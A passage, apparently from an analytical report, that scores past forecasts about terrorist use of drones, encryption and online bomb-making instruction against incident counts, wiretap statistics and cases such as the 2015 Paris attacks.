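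This explanation also fits some of the worried forecasters. Gormley was much more concerned than those who dismissed the threat, but he too concentrated on aircraft large enough to do serious damage in one strike. However, Gartenstein-Ross's account is one person's recollection. He concludes from it that counter-terrorism analysts tend to understate how much terrorists will adapt, which the published forecasts do not clearly support. Several overstated the likely harm, as one would expect if worried people write most of them.

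### Two decades of failed attempts

For a long time the sceptics seemed to be right. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo experimented with a remote-controlled helicopter for spreading sarin, then chose a truck. In 2002 the Colombian army reported finding nine small remote-controlled planes at a base it had captured from FARC rebels. Hezbollah flew an Iranian-supplied drone over northern Israel in 2004. It stayed for nearly half an hour and hurt nobody, but it caused a wave of anxiety, according to the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies.

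Early lists made the activity look more advanced than it was. Louis Mizell, a former American intelligence officer, counted 43 cases involving 14 groups by October 2002, but his total included threats and development work as well as actual use. Rassler found unproven or false cases in later lists. One was an alleged al-Qaeda plot to attack the 2001 G8 summit in Genoa with remote-controlled planes, which Gormley cited from press reports. Rassler's own list had thirteen cases involving individuals, only one with a proven tie to al-Qaeda. It also had four groups with lasting drone programmes, all of which held territory: Hezbollah, Hamas, the Islamic State and Jabhat Fateh al-Sham, a jihadist group in Syria.

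Rassler published in October 2016, just as the first confirmed deaths occurred. Kurdish forces shot down an Islamic State drone, and a bomb hidden inside killed two fighters who were examining it. Rassler rated an attack with a single remote-controlled drone as moderately probable and its likely death toll as low to moderate. He expected the threat to become more complicated over the next five to ten years as commercial drones improved, and thought groups of drones could kill more people.

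### The Islamic State's programme

Within months the Islamic State was regularly bombing its enemies from the air. According to Rassler's *The Islamic State and Drones* (2018), the drone bombings peaked in the spring of 2017, during the battle for Mosul, at between 60 and more than 100 a month across Iraq and Syria. General Raymond Thomas, head of US Special Operations Command, described a day early that year when 70 drones flew and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped. The troops below could respond only with small arms.

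Rassler thinks that planning began at least a year before the bombing campaign, so the group developed its drones less quickly than it appeared to. It bought drones and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Two Bangladeshi brothers played a large part, using companies they had set up in Britain, Spain and Bangladesh to move money and equipment. Investigators traced nine recovered drones to purchases through other firms, so there were probably several supply networks. Centralised, bureaucratic manufacturing then enabled the group to modify the drones in large numbers.

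Rassler writes that the campaign "did not result in a large number of deaths". This is the best evidence about harm, but it probably understates how much drones helped the Islamic State, which also used them to film targets, correct mortar and rocket fire, and direct suicide drivers through Mosul's streets. If a mortar shell kills someone because a drone operator corrected the aim, the death will usually count as a mortar death. On the ladder of outcomes in the previous section, the programme clearly reached better performance. The Islamic State still lost Mosul, and it is unknown whether the programme raised the total number killed.

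The decline was almost as quick as the rise. The group seems to have kept up its pace until at least June 2017, but in September there were only seven reported sightings. Sightings and bombings are different measures, so these figures do not give an exact rate of decline. They also do not show what caused it. The coalition had tried to block commercial drones over Mosul, and American aircraft had attacked drones and their operators, but the Islamic State was also losing its cities, workshops and skilled people. It did not give up drones entirely, and the Syrian army was still seizing them in December 2018, according to the Meir Amit Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center's *ISIS’s use of drones in Syria and Iraq*.

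### Groups that get drones from a state

Broekaert and Clarke point out in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* that the Islamic State was unusual in building its drone programme without a state sponsor. Iran has supplied drones to allied groups since 2004. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that these drones transformed the battlefield in the Middle East, because groups that once relied on inaccurate rockets could now hit targets hundreds of miles away and could afford many such strikes. In January 2024 a drone launched by an Iran-backed militia killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. That July a drone launched by the Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen, killed a man in Tel Aviv.

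These are stronger capability gains than the Islamic State's, since the groups could not otherwise have struck so accurately at that distance. They also support Gormley's view that a complex long-range weapon would require a state's help, but they are little evidence of what a terrorist could achieve with a drone from a shop. The distinction affects any worldwide count, because more than 90 percent of drone attacks by non-state groups take place in the Middle East and North Africa, according to *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025).

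### The spread since 2023

By 2023, drone use had spread well beyond the first few militant groups. CREST, a British security research centre, cites a study by Håvard Haugstvedt that linked 18 groups to more than five drone attacks each between 2013 and 2023. In most of Africa and Latin America, however, drone use rose steeply only after 2023.

*AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) records 245 drone incidents in seven West and Central African countries. The record starts in September 2023, when JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, bombed a militia camp in central Mali. By April 2025 JNIM had used drones in three countries. The Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a separatist movement in northern Mali, started later and advanced faster. In March 2026 it sent about 25 drones in two waves against a military camp at Gao airport. Air defences stopped most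 of the first wave but failed against the second. JNIM, which carries out the most strikes, had by then shown no new capability for over a year.

Other counts for the region are much lower. ADF Magazine reports nearly 60 drone attacks by African insurgents in 2025, almost triple the year before, or about 80 over the two years. Unless the first half of 2026 was extraordinarily busy, the figure of 245 must count something different. Figures from Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), an organisation that monitors political violence, vary with how the incidents are described. Channel Africa's *Jihadist groups expand drone warfare across West Africa* gives at least 69 JNIM drone strikes since 2023, while The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) links JNIM to more than 100 cases of drone violence over three years. The Guardian also gives 16 incidents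 for the Islamic State's West Africa branch, which is most active in Nigeria. Ten were attacks and six were surveillance.

Even for a single attack, it can be hard to tell whether a drone was used. Some reports of the Islamic State's January 2026 assault on Niamey airport, in Niger, describe explosives delivered by drone, while others mention only mortars and rocket-propelled grenades. Serwat (2026) therefore writes "if a drone was used" in *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack*.

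One of the two main counts for Colombia is more than twice the other, but both show a very steep rise, according to The Guardian (2026). Greater Belize Media's *Drones Are Becoming Organized Crime’s Weapon of Choice Across Latin America* reports that ACLED has recorded roughly 670 armed-drone events across Latin America since 2018, more than 72 percent of them between January 2025 and August 2026. That is about 24 a month in the later period, up from about two a month in the previous seven years.

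| Area | Period | Count | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven West and Central African countries | September 2023 to 3 July 2026 | 245 incidents | Lyammouri and Milnes |
| Africa, insurgent groups | 2025 | Nearly 60 attacks | ADF Magazine |
| Colombia, ACLED's count | 2023, 2024, 2025 | 1, 38, 149 attacks | The Guardian |
| Colombia, defence ministry's count | 2023, 2024, 2025 | 0, 61, 333 attacks | The Guardian |
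| Latin America | 2018 to August 2026 | About 670 events | Greater Belize Media |

Many of these attackers are not terrorists by most definitions. The FLA is a rebel movement, and many of the Latin American users are criminal gangs. A forecaster who predicted that terrorists would use drones should not get full credit when a cartel uses them to attack its rivals.

The table also measures adoption, not harm. Lyammouri and Milnes provide some evidence on harm from a simulation based on the incident record and Ukrainian training data. In simulated assaults by drones and ground fighters together, giving soldiers portable equipment raised the share of drones they stopped from 10 to 29 percent, but casualties hardly fell because the ground force completed the attack anyway. If the simulation is realistic, drones add less to these assaults than the pictures suggest. In simulated attacks by drones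 alone, better defences reduced losses considerably, so those attacks do depend on the technology.

### Europe and North America

By contrast, there was no confirmed case of a terrorist killing anyone with a drone in the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States or Canada up to late November 2026.

In 2011 the FBI arrested Rezwan Ferdaus, an American who wanted to fly explosive-laden model planes into the Pentagon and the Capitol. He believed he was working for al-Qaeda, but Rassler notes that he was in contact only with FBI representatives, so the case is better evidence of interest in drone attacks than of the ability to carry them out. In February 2022 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, told a Senate committee that the bureau was investigating "several instances" of people in the United States trying to arm drones with homemade bombs.

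The most serious cases date from 2026. In June the FBI said it had stopped a plan to attack a martial arts event at the White House with explosive drones and snipers. sUAS News' *FBI thwarts multi-drone terror plot targeting Trump’s White House UFC event* (2026) reports at least five arrests and says the alleged plotters hoped to force some 4,300 spectators to evacuate. In the autumn the United States withdrew B-1 bombers from RAF Fairford, an air base in England. Israel National News' *Iranian drone plot behind threat to US bombers at UK base* (2026), citing The New York Times, attributes the withdrawal to an Iranian drone plot.

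American prosecutors charged three men in November over a wider campaign. The US Department of Justice's *Three Iranian-Backed Operatives Indicted For Their Roles In Nearly 20 Terrorist Attacks* (2026) covers attacks and attempts in Europe and the United States, and ABC News' *US charges 3 men with plotting terror attacks* (2026) lists Fairford among the targets. These are allegations, and the nearly 20 attacks and attempts did not necessarily all involve drones. There are therefore three named plots, made up of one sting operation and two recent cases that no court had yet tested.

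Sightings are a poor guide to actual drone use. In December 2018 reports of drones closed London's Gatwick airport for more than a day and disrupted about 1,000 flights. Police never found a drone or charged an operator, so the case is unconfirmed, though nobody has proved that every witness was mistaken. Six years later the FBI received more than 5,000 reports of drones over New Jersey and neighbouring states. Only about 100 produced leads, and some of the reported drones were aeroplanes, helicopters or stars. The November 2026 incident at RAF Lakenheath, an air base in England, is harder to dismiss. According to The News International's *US forces repel drone swarm at UK airbase in November* (2026), which relays the Financial Times, American forces used counter-drone equipment against about half a dozen drones and suspected a link to Iran. The incident is unresolved because nobody recovered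 any of the drones.

If 2026 ends without a fatal attack, it will be the tenth year in a row without one since the Islamic State's first killing. Laplace's rule, explained in the previous section, then gives a probability of 1 ÷ 12, or about 8 percent, of a fatal attack in 2027. Two of the three named plots date from 2026, which is a reason to estimate somewhat higher.

### Scoring the forecasts part by part

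None of these forecasters gave a numerical probability, so scoring each part of their forecasts in words is more useful than guessing at a Brier score.

| Forecast | Direction | Date | Place | Method | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gormley, 2005 | Right | None given | No such attack in the US | Wrong kind of aircraft | Untested |
| Miasnikov, 2004 and 2011 | Right | None given | Mostly wrong so far | Largely right | Too high so far |
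| RAND, 2008 | Right | None given | Covered the US only | Right for the US | Right for the US |
| Rassler, 2016 | Right | Right, within five to ten years | Left open | Right | Right so far |
| Rassler, 2018 | Right | None given | Right, but vague | Right | Not specified |

The 2018 forecast was published after the Islamic State's programme had collapsed. It was that other kinds of group would use similar drones in other theatres, and would use several at once. Both happened, although the first recorded strike in the Sahel came five years later.

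The forecasters all correctly predicted that terrorists would use drones, but without dates their forecasts were of little use to anyone deciding how much to spend on preparation. Someone who read Gormley in 2005 and prepared immediately would have done so eleven years before the first confirmed death from a terrorist drone, which was in Iraq. The United States has still had no confirmed deaths.

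The absence of such an attack in 21 years does not refute Gormley, who called it improbable. If he meant a 2 percent chance each year, the probability of 21 years without an attack was about 65 percent. If he meant 10 percent each year, it was only 11 percent. He was less accurate about the aircraft, because the ones he set aside for their small loads mattered most among groups that states did not supply. Miasnikov predicted the method more accurately but expected attacks on crowds in cities, whereas most drone bombs have fallen on soldiers, police and rival fighters.

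RAND's study looks most accurate for the United States, but a prediction of no change would have been just as accurate there every year. The same prediction would have been badly wrong in Iraq in 2016 and in Mali in 2023. RAND was not trying to forecast either war. Its comparison of drones with guns and bombs was sound for a terrorist choosing one way to attack an American target. It did not address an army under siege that could use drones alongside its car bombs.

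Rassler's 2016 forecast has the best record overall, but it also had the shortest lead time. Hezbollah had reportedly dropped two small bombs from a drone in Syria that August, and the Islamic State was already experimenting with drones.

### Why the gains came late and stayed mostly in war zones

Price and ease of use explain part of the delay. In 2005 a suitable autopilot cost about $5,000, and a group still had to install it in an aircraft and test it without attracting attention. A decade later a consumer could buy a small drone with its flight controls, navigation and camera already working together. Gormley was right that integrating the parts took skill, but manufacturers then did that work for every customer. Rassler quotes one aviation writer who judged the Islamic State's drones to be no more sophisticated than an average hobbyist's.

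Price can't explain where attackers have used drones, though. Someone in Manchester or Ohio can buy a drone more easily than a militia in Mali can, so if cheap drones were enough, attackers in the West should have used them early.

The militias had the advantage of fighting in a war zone, where armed groups can capture munitions and lose drones while practising without a neighbour calling the police. Stratfor's *When Drones Attack* pointed out after the Mosul campaign that attackers had relied on military munitions, and that the difficulty of getting these or making a substitute would limit attacks elsewhere. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that a new capability takes months to years of preparation, and that the share of attacks by operators with only basic skills fell from about 71 percent in 2024 to 43 percent in 2025.

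War also spreads knowledge of drones. African groups took up commercial drones later than those in the Middle East, but Daily Maverick (2025) reports that armed groups in Africa have drawn inspiration and adapted technology from the war in Ukraine. Small, dispersed workshops make many of the attack drones used in that war, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Moving Targets* considers the technology within reach of well-supported extremist groups. In the Sahel, groups now match each other's new capabilities faster than before, sometimes within two months.

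Countermeasures probably matter as well, but their effect is hard to isolate. In the Sahel, defenders used counter-drone systems in only ten of the 245 incidents. Western airports and bases have more protection, but most places where people gather have little, and terrorists in Europe have attacked such places with knives and vehicles rather than drones. This suggests that cheaper methods and the fear of arrest explain more of the gap than jammers do. The Islamic State's weakness abroad also contributed. At the height of the alarm, RANE's *Beyond the Buzz* (2017) cautioned that the group might not manage elsewhere what it could do in its own region, because it had long struggled to project its capabilities overseas.

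A state can overcome several of these obstacles by providing munitions, training and money to people who hold no territory. If the allegations about Fairford are true, the gap between war zones and Western countries will narrow sooner for state-backed attackers than for a lone attacker with a shop-bought drone.

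## Encryption: what was predicted and what investigators met

Predictions about encryption are harder to score than predictions about drones, because when encryption works, investigators can't tell what they have missed. Only someone with the right key can unscramble an encrypted message. Older chat services scrambled messages only on the way to the company's servers, so police with a court order could get readable copies there. With end-to-end encryption, messages stay scrambled until they reach the recipient's phone, so the company has no readable copies to hand over. The company can still give police metadata, such as who messaged whom, as Robert Graham explains in *How Terrorists Use Encryption*. Phones and computers can also encrypt the files stored on them, so police may have a suspect's phone but be unable to open it.

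Warnings about encryption usually combine the claims that terrorists will use it, that investigators will lose evidence, and that more attacks will succeed. On the ladder of outcomes described earlier, the first claim concerns use and the second concerns better performance, since lost evidence lowers an attacker's risk of discovery. The third is on a higher rung and needs its own evidence.

### The Clipper chip and the first estimates

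In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government kept copies of the keys for police to use when they had legal authority. Officials argued that wiretaps were essential against terrorists, kidnappers and drug dealers, and that the country should act before encryption became a serious obstacle. Hardly anyone bought phones with the chip and the plan failed, but the warnings continued. Later in the decade Louis Freeh, the FBI's director, told senators that widespread encryption without a way in for police "will devastate our ability to fight crime and terrorism", according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. He did not say when this would happen or how the damage would be measured. A milder forecast from the 1990s, preserved by Elon University, was that criminal and terrorist groups could use encryption to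 protect their communications and files, which threatened any investigation that depended on wiretaps or computer records.

In *Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Denning and Baugh (1997) estimated how often investigators met encryption. Dorothy Denning was a computer scientist who had defended Clipper, and William Baugh worked for a defence contractor. They sent questionnaires to investigators and asked the FBI's computer forensics team, which estimated that it had met encryption in 5 to 6 percent of about 2,000 cases in 1996. Denning and Baugh applied the lower percentage to rough totals for all computer forensics cases and arrived at 500 to 1,000 encrypted cases worldwide, growing by 50 to 100 percent a year.

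This range of growth rates is too wide to be much use as a forecast. After ten years, 500 cases growing at 50 percent a year become about 29,000, while 1,000 cases doubling every year become about a million. No comparable worldwide count exists to check either figure against, and the cases involved crimes of all kinds, of which terrorism was a small part.

Denning and Baugh's other findings have held up better. Encryption had not stopped most of the investigations they heard about. Suspects gave police the key, or police found it on a disk, guessed the password or used other evidence. Ramzi Yousef, who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, had encrypted files, but prosecutors could have convicted him without them. Encryption still delayed some cases by months or years, and a few cost agencies hundreds of thousands of dollars. Denning and Baugh expected the success rate to fall once companies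 built strong encryption into popular products, because many criminals would use whatever came installed. They also asked for continuing data on whether encryption changed each investigation's result, which is more useful than a count of how often it turned up.

### Messages hidden in pictures

Early in 2001, USA Today reported that terrorists were hiding messages inside images on the internet, a technique called steganography. Other news outlets repeated the story and named auction sites such as eBay. None of them offered evidence that a reader could check.

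For *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet*, Provos and Honeyman (2001), two computer scientists at the University of Michigan, searched for hidden messages in two million images from eBay auctions. Their software looked for the statistical traces that hiding programs leave, and it flagged about 17,000 images. Most were probably false positives, since even a small error rate produces thousands in a sample that large. About 15,000 seemed to come from one program, so Provos and Honeyman had some sixty computers try to guess the passwords. The computers found the passwords for test images that the researchers had planted, but no genuine hidden message.

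In tests, the detector had missed up to 60 percent of images made with the program, and an earlier study had found nearly a quarter of people's passwords easy to guess. If both figures applied here, the search would have found about one hidden message in ten. If the two million pictures had contained 30 such messages, the search would have had a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. Regular use of the program on eBay therefore looks unlikely. But a terrorist cell may need only a few messages, and it could have used another website or a program that the detector couldn't catch.

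Al-Qaeda seems to have used the technique at some point. The Jackson School of International Studies mentions a report that the group hid documents in a pornographic video. So the warning that terrorists might hide messages this way was right, but no evidence supported the claim that they were regularly doing so on auction sites.

### "Going dark" and the reply

In 2014 Apple and Google announced that they would encrypt phones by default. James Comey, then the FBI's director, began a public campaign about "going dark", the bureau's phrase for losing access to communications and data that it had legal authority to obtain. The FBI had few figures to support the campaign. In September 2015 Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, admitted that the bureau had done "a really bad job collecting empirical data", according to The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories*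 (2015).

A group convened at Harvard replied in February 2016 with a report called *Don't Panic*. It predicted that encryption would not spread everywhere, because many companies earn money from reading their users' data. It also predicted that metadata would stay readable and that internet-connected devices would give investigators new sources. An interview in The Cipher Brief's *Making Progress on the Going Dark Debate* also argues that the spread of sensors could offset some of the access lost to encryption.

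The first part of this forecast did badly. Two months later, WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption for all of its roughly one billion users. The companies running the most popular messaging services were evidently willing to give up the ability to read messages. The prediction about other sources of evidence did better, as the Paris investigation described below suggests.

### What the wiretap figures record

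American courts publish a yearly count of wiretaps in criminal cases, and since 2000 it has included how often encryption was encountered. The Verge Today's *Government wiretaps foiled by encryption for the first time* reports 109 such cases from 2000 to 2011 and says encryption blocked investigators in none of them. This is hard to reconcile with Freeh's testimony, which Denning and Baugh cite, that encryption had frustrated 12 intercepts in 1996 alone. Either the problem went away for a while or the cases were counted differently.

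Sceptics cited the low numbers. The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) pointed out that state investigators had met encryption in only seven wiretaps in 2015, down from 22 the year before, and federal investigators in six out of 1,403. The latest figures, in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, are very different.

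| Year | Wiretaps with encryption | Not deciphered | Share of all authorised wiretaps with encryption | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2011 | 109 | 0 | Under 1% | The Verge Today |
| 2012 | 15 | 4 | 0.4% | The Verge Today |
| 2015 | 13 | 4 federal | 0.3% | The Intercept |
| 2023 | 472 | 425 | 22% | Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts |
| 2024 | 608 | 533 | About 27% | Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts |
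| 2025 | 525 | 486 | 30% | Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts |

The Intercept was right about 2015, but that year was a very poor guide to the next ten. The share of wiretaps with encryption rose about a hundredfold, and in 2025 investigators failed to decipher the messages in 93 percent of the encrypted wiretaps. The number of encrypted wiretaps fell in 2025 only because the total number of wiretaps fell faster. The total fell partly because the Drug Enforcement Administration had cleared a large backlog the year before.

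These counts can understate the problem, because police may not apply for a wiretap if they expect to hear nothing useful. Suppose they want to tap 100 suspects, 60 of whom use only encrypted apps, and they don't apply for 50 of those 60. They will tap the other 50 suspects and encounter encryption in 10 cases. The published share will be 20 percent, although the true share is 60 percent.

Authorised wiretaps fell by 58 percent between 2015 and 2025, almost entirely in orders that listed narcotics as the most serious offence. Drug dealers may have moved to apps that police can't tap, but prosecutors may also have changed their priorities or how they fill in the reporting forms. Lawyers at Zuckerman Spaeder note that the forms have overlapping categories and that prosecutors often send them late or not at all. For 2025, data were missing for 329 of the 1,735 authorised wiretaps. Investigators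 probably met encryption in about 37 percent of the rest.

The counts can also exaggerate how much encryption hinders investigators, because a wiretap is recorded as encrypted even if investigators could follow other conversations on the same phone. A case can also succeed when some messages go unread. Arrests from wiretaps rose by 3 percent in 2025, to 5,633, while the number of wiretaps fell by 24 percent.

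The wiretap figures are good evidence that encryption now blocks many criminal wiretaps, but they contain almost no information about terrorists. About half of the 2025 wiretaps were mainly for narcotics, and the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts leaves out all interceptions under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law American agencies use to watch suspected foreign spies and terrorists.

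### The phones the FBI counted more than once

The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* explains that the dispute began with wiretaps, which catch messages as people send them, and later spread to stored data, such as the contents of a locked phone. In January 2018 Comey's successor, Christopher Wray, said that in the previous fiscal year the FBI could not open 7,775 devices that it had legal authority to search. He added that each one was "tied to a specific subject", or to a victim or a threat, according to the ABA Journal's *FBI overestimated the number of encrypted phones*.

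That May the FBI withdrew the figure. Since April 2016 it had counted many phones more than once because it drew on three databases, WLRN (2018) reported. The FBI internally estimated the true number at about 1,200, and Wray's figure was more than six times that. The FBI had already used the wrong number to support a budget request for $21.6 million, according to Stanford CIS (2018).

Someone might have caught the mistake sooner by comparing it with the previous year's figure, which KGOU gives as 650. A twelvefold rise in one year should have prompted a check. Still, 1,200 would be nearly double 650, so the problem may well have been growing, as the bureau said, even though the bureau overstated its size. Neither number measures what happened to the cases.

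### What is known about Paris

On 13 November 2015, ten Islamic State attackers struck a stadium, several cafés and the Bataclan concert hall in Paris, killing 130 people. Within days, anonymous European officials blamed encryption but "offered no evidence", according to GBH's *After Paris Attacks, Encrypted Communication Is Back in Spotlight* (2015). A report that the attackers had communicated over PlayStation consoles proved wrong. Richard Burr, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the attacks "a wake-up call", and Senator John McCain promised legislation, Fortune (2015) reported.

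Early evidence pointed to ordinary phones and texts. *Signs Point to Unencrypted Communications Between Terror Suspects* (The Intercept, 2015) reported that Abdelhamid Abaaoud, who led the Paris attackers, did not seem to encrypt his phone or his messages. Just before the Bataclan attack, one of the gunmen sent an unencrypted text to a Belgian number. The report of a French parliamentary inquiry, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête* (Fenech and Pietrasanta, 2016), quotes the text: "on est partis, on commence" ("we're off, we're starting"). CNN (2016), which obtained French police documents, counted 21 calls and two texts between the two phones in little more than a day. The teams used new phones and soon threw them away, according to a French police report cited by the Washington Examiner.

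The attackers also had encryption. At 2.14 that afternoon the Bataclan team downloaded Telegram, a messaging app that offers end-to-end encryption and self-deleting messages. CNN found no mention of recovered Telegram content in the police documents and thought some messages would probably never come to light. In December, according to The Washington Times (2015), officials said that the attackers had used Telegram and WhatsApp among themselves for some time before the attacks, but that nobody might ever learn what they had written.

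The attackers probably used encrypted apps, but it's unclear how much or for what. The lack of recovered messages is consistent with either heavy use or very little. In *For Counterterrorism Experts, Absence of Evidence Equals Encryption* (2016), the surveillance blog emptywheel complained about experts who took the missing messages as proof of encryption. Telegram was downloaded to the Bataclan phone only about seven hours before the attack, so it can't have hidden months of planning on that phone. According to Graham, the attackers had met in safe houses in Belgium to plan.

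The authorities also missed chances that had nothing to do with encryption. In August 2015 French police questioned Reda Hame, whom Abaaoud had told to attack a crowd, perhaps at a concert. Hame told them that an attack was "going to happen soon". He had learned how to report back using encryption but, according to Graham, had forgotten the passwords. Samy Amimour, one of the Bataclan gunmen, had left for Syria while under court supervision in France. The morning after the attacks, police stopped a car carrying another member of the team, Salah Abdeslam, and let him go because they had not yet connected him to the case.

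### The police's best argument

Abaaoud's earlier plots support law enforcement's case better than the Paris attacks do. In January 2015 Belgian police stormed a house in Verviers and broke up a cell linked to him. A Brussels court heard that they had listened to its members for two months, according to the Jewish Journal's *Phone tap led police to Belgian ISIS cell, court hears* (2016). The plotters' cover names, such as "Fatty", did not prevent the raid. The New York Times, in a passage quoted by emptywheel, described other operatives sent to Europe in 2014 and early 2015 whose calls and unencrypted messages the authorities had intercepted. Graham recounts that American intercepts also helped stop a 2006 plot against transatlantic airliners and Najibullah Zazi's 2009 plan to bomb New York. Some of these plots might have gone ahead if the authorities had been unable to read or hear the messages.

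Ten months after Verviers, Abaaoud's men attacked Paris, and no intercepted message gave them away. This is about the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison in the public evidence, but the cell had made two changes at once, using encrypted apps and repeatedly replacing its phones. In *Are the Authorities Confusing a PRISM Problem with an Encryption Problem?*, emptywheel argues that disposable phones and vanishing messages probably protected the attackers more than encryption. That is partly guesswork, but police can't listen to a phone they don't know about, whether or not its owner uses encryption.

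The loss of evidence is clearer in other cases. On the morning of an attack in Garland, Texas, in May 2015, one of the gunmen exchanged 109 encrypted messages with an Islamic State member in Syria who was coaching sympathisers abroad, and the FBI could not read any of them. A year later, The Express Tribune reported that Patrick Calvar, France's domestic intelligence chief, had called Telegram "the main network used by terrorists" and said his service ran into encryption problems every day. Calvar had an interest in getting more powers, but his account fits what other investigators were finding. Al-Qaeda had released its own encryption tool in 2007, but by 2016 Islamic State supporters did not need special software because they could use the same free apps as everyone else.

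### Other ways to find out

When investigators can't read a message, they may still learn who sent it and where the phone was. After the Paris attacks, location records for the phone that sent the Bataclan text led police to a hotel where the attackers had stayed, according to CIO's *How tech led to the death of France's public enemy number 1*. By March 2016 French and Belgian investigators had given Europol, the EU's police agency, data on nine million telephone communications.

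Investigators also get leads when people talk. A public appeal for witnesses in France brought in 17,897 calls. Three produced decisive leads, including one that helped police find Abaaoud, who died in a raid five days after the attacks. The witness said he had been planning another attack, on a shopping district, so the tip may have saved lives. Abdeslam stayed hidden for four months, until he or an accomplice phoned someone the police were watching.

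Investigators can search devices too. In 2016 Belgian police recovered a laptop that had belonged to the suspected bomb-maker for the Paris and Brussels attacks. He had wiped much of it, but weeks of analysis still yielded evidence about the network, according to CNN's *Discarded laptop yields revelations on network behind Brussels, Paris attacks*. British police had earlier read the messages of Rajib Karim, an airline employee plotting with al-Qaeda, despite what they called the most sophisticated encryption they had seen in a British terrorist case. He had left the means of decoding them on his computer. Denning and Baugh described similar successes in 1997, when investigators usually got around the encryption rather than breaking it.

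However, police found the laptop only after the Brussels bombings and the hotel only after the Paris attacks. Such evidence helps convict people and catch accomplices, but it came too late to prevent those attacks, whereas the Verviers wiretap let police stop an attack before it happened. Metadata can give advance warning, but only if investigators already know which of many thousands of contacts to look at. Informants can too, though they are hard to place inside a small group of childhood friends like Abaaoud's.

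### How the three claims stand

The first claim was right. Terrorists were encrypting files by the mid-1990s, and by 2016 Islamic State supporters in Europe routinely used encrypted messaging. This was easy to predict, since terrorists use most things the public uses.

The second prediction also came true, but much later than Freeh implied. For more than a decade after his warning, encryption stopped few wiretaps, according to official counts. That changed when companies built encryption into ordinary phones and apps, as Denning and Baugh had expected. Investigators now lose the content of many conversations, and no one has measured how much of that loss other evidence makes up for.

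European governments still want access to encrypted data. In April 2025 the European Commission presented ProtectEU, a security strategy that included work on lawful access, according to PC Format's *Unia Europejska* (2025). A separate EU scheme lets companies scan private messages for child abuse material. In July 2026 the European Parliament excluded end-to-end encrypted chats from it, as Euronews' *EU Parliament excludes end-to-end chats from message-scanning regime* (2026) reported, and later that month the EU extended the scheme until 2028. Even if a law forced companies to provide access, investigators might not recover much evidence about terrorists. *Banning Encryption to Stop Terrorists* counted more than 180 messaging apps, 31 of which had code that anyone could copy and change. Careful plotters could leave the popular apps for one of these, though careless ones would probably stay.

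The evidence for the third claim is weak. In the ten years after the Paris attacks, end-to-end encryption became standard, and no terrorist attack in the European Union killed as many people as the Paris attacks had. But the Islamic State lost its territory in the same period, so encryption could have helped individual plots while the number of serious plots fell. Separating these effects would require a record of how many organised plots police stopped, how many they missed and how each group communicated. Intelligence services keep much of that information secret.

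*In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and found that the overall threat had persisted without changing fundamentally. The attacks that the services found hard to detect were simple ones by lone actors and small cells, who can act quickly with whatever is to hand and may be unknown to the authorities. Encryption could matter a good deal to a cell that has to communicate because it takes orders from abroad, but it matters much less to someone who plans a knife attack alone and tells nobody.

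## Online instruction: from bomb manuals to remote coaches

Even an attacker who messages nobody may need to learn how to build a weapon. Before the internet, that usually took a book or a teacher. For three decades, officials and researchers have warned that online instruction would replace both. They first warned about manuals, which give every reader the same text, and later about people who coach attackers from a distance, answering their questions and calming them. A coach can do much more than a manual, so we may learn little about coaches from evidence about manuals.

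### The warnings of the 1990s

In April 1995 a truck bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. Within hours somebody posted instructions for a similar bomb online, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on such material the following month. Robert Litt of the Justice Department testified that both children and would-be terrorists could get detailed instructions, and that the problem would grow as more families went online. The chairman, Arlen Specter, asked whether he knew of any crime that had resulted. Litt replied, "No Senator, we do not," according to *Internet As Terrorist* (Meeks, 1995), by a journalist openly hostile to regulation.

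Frank Tuerkheimer, a law professor and former federal prosecutor, told the hearing that a ban would be futile. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Hate Speech on Internet Called Protected by Constitution*, he argued that terrorists were unlikely to use the internet, where the police might trace them, and would go to a library instead. He had brought a government manual and an encyclopaedia to show that the information was already in print. Libraries did hold the information, but terrorists went on to use the internet.

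Congress asked the Justice Department to study the question. The White House Domestic Policy Council's *Report on Bombmaking Information on the Internet*, which summarizes the findings, differs greatly from Litt's answer. In at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings between 1985 and June 1996, investigators recovered instructions that suspects had gotten from the internet. Few people were online before the 1990s, so most of these cases were probably recent, and some may have happened after the hearing.

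The figure is good evidence of adoption, but it doesn't show how many of the bombers would have managed with a book. The Department of Justice's *Report on the Availability of Bombmaking Information* (1997) found that printed instructions were also easy to get, even at the Library of Congress. Law enforcement officials expected online information to keep playing a "significant role" in terrorism, but their forecast gave no date or threshold. In the Senate debate that year, according to the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), a supporter of new restrictions cited an estimate of more than 1,600 "mayhem manuals" in circulation. That estimate measures supply, and most of the manuals may have had no violent readers.

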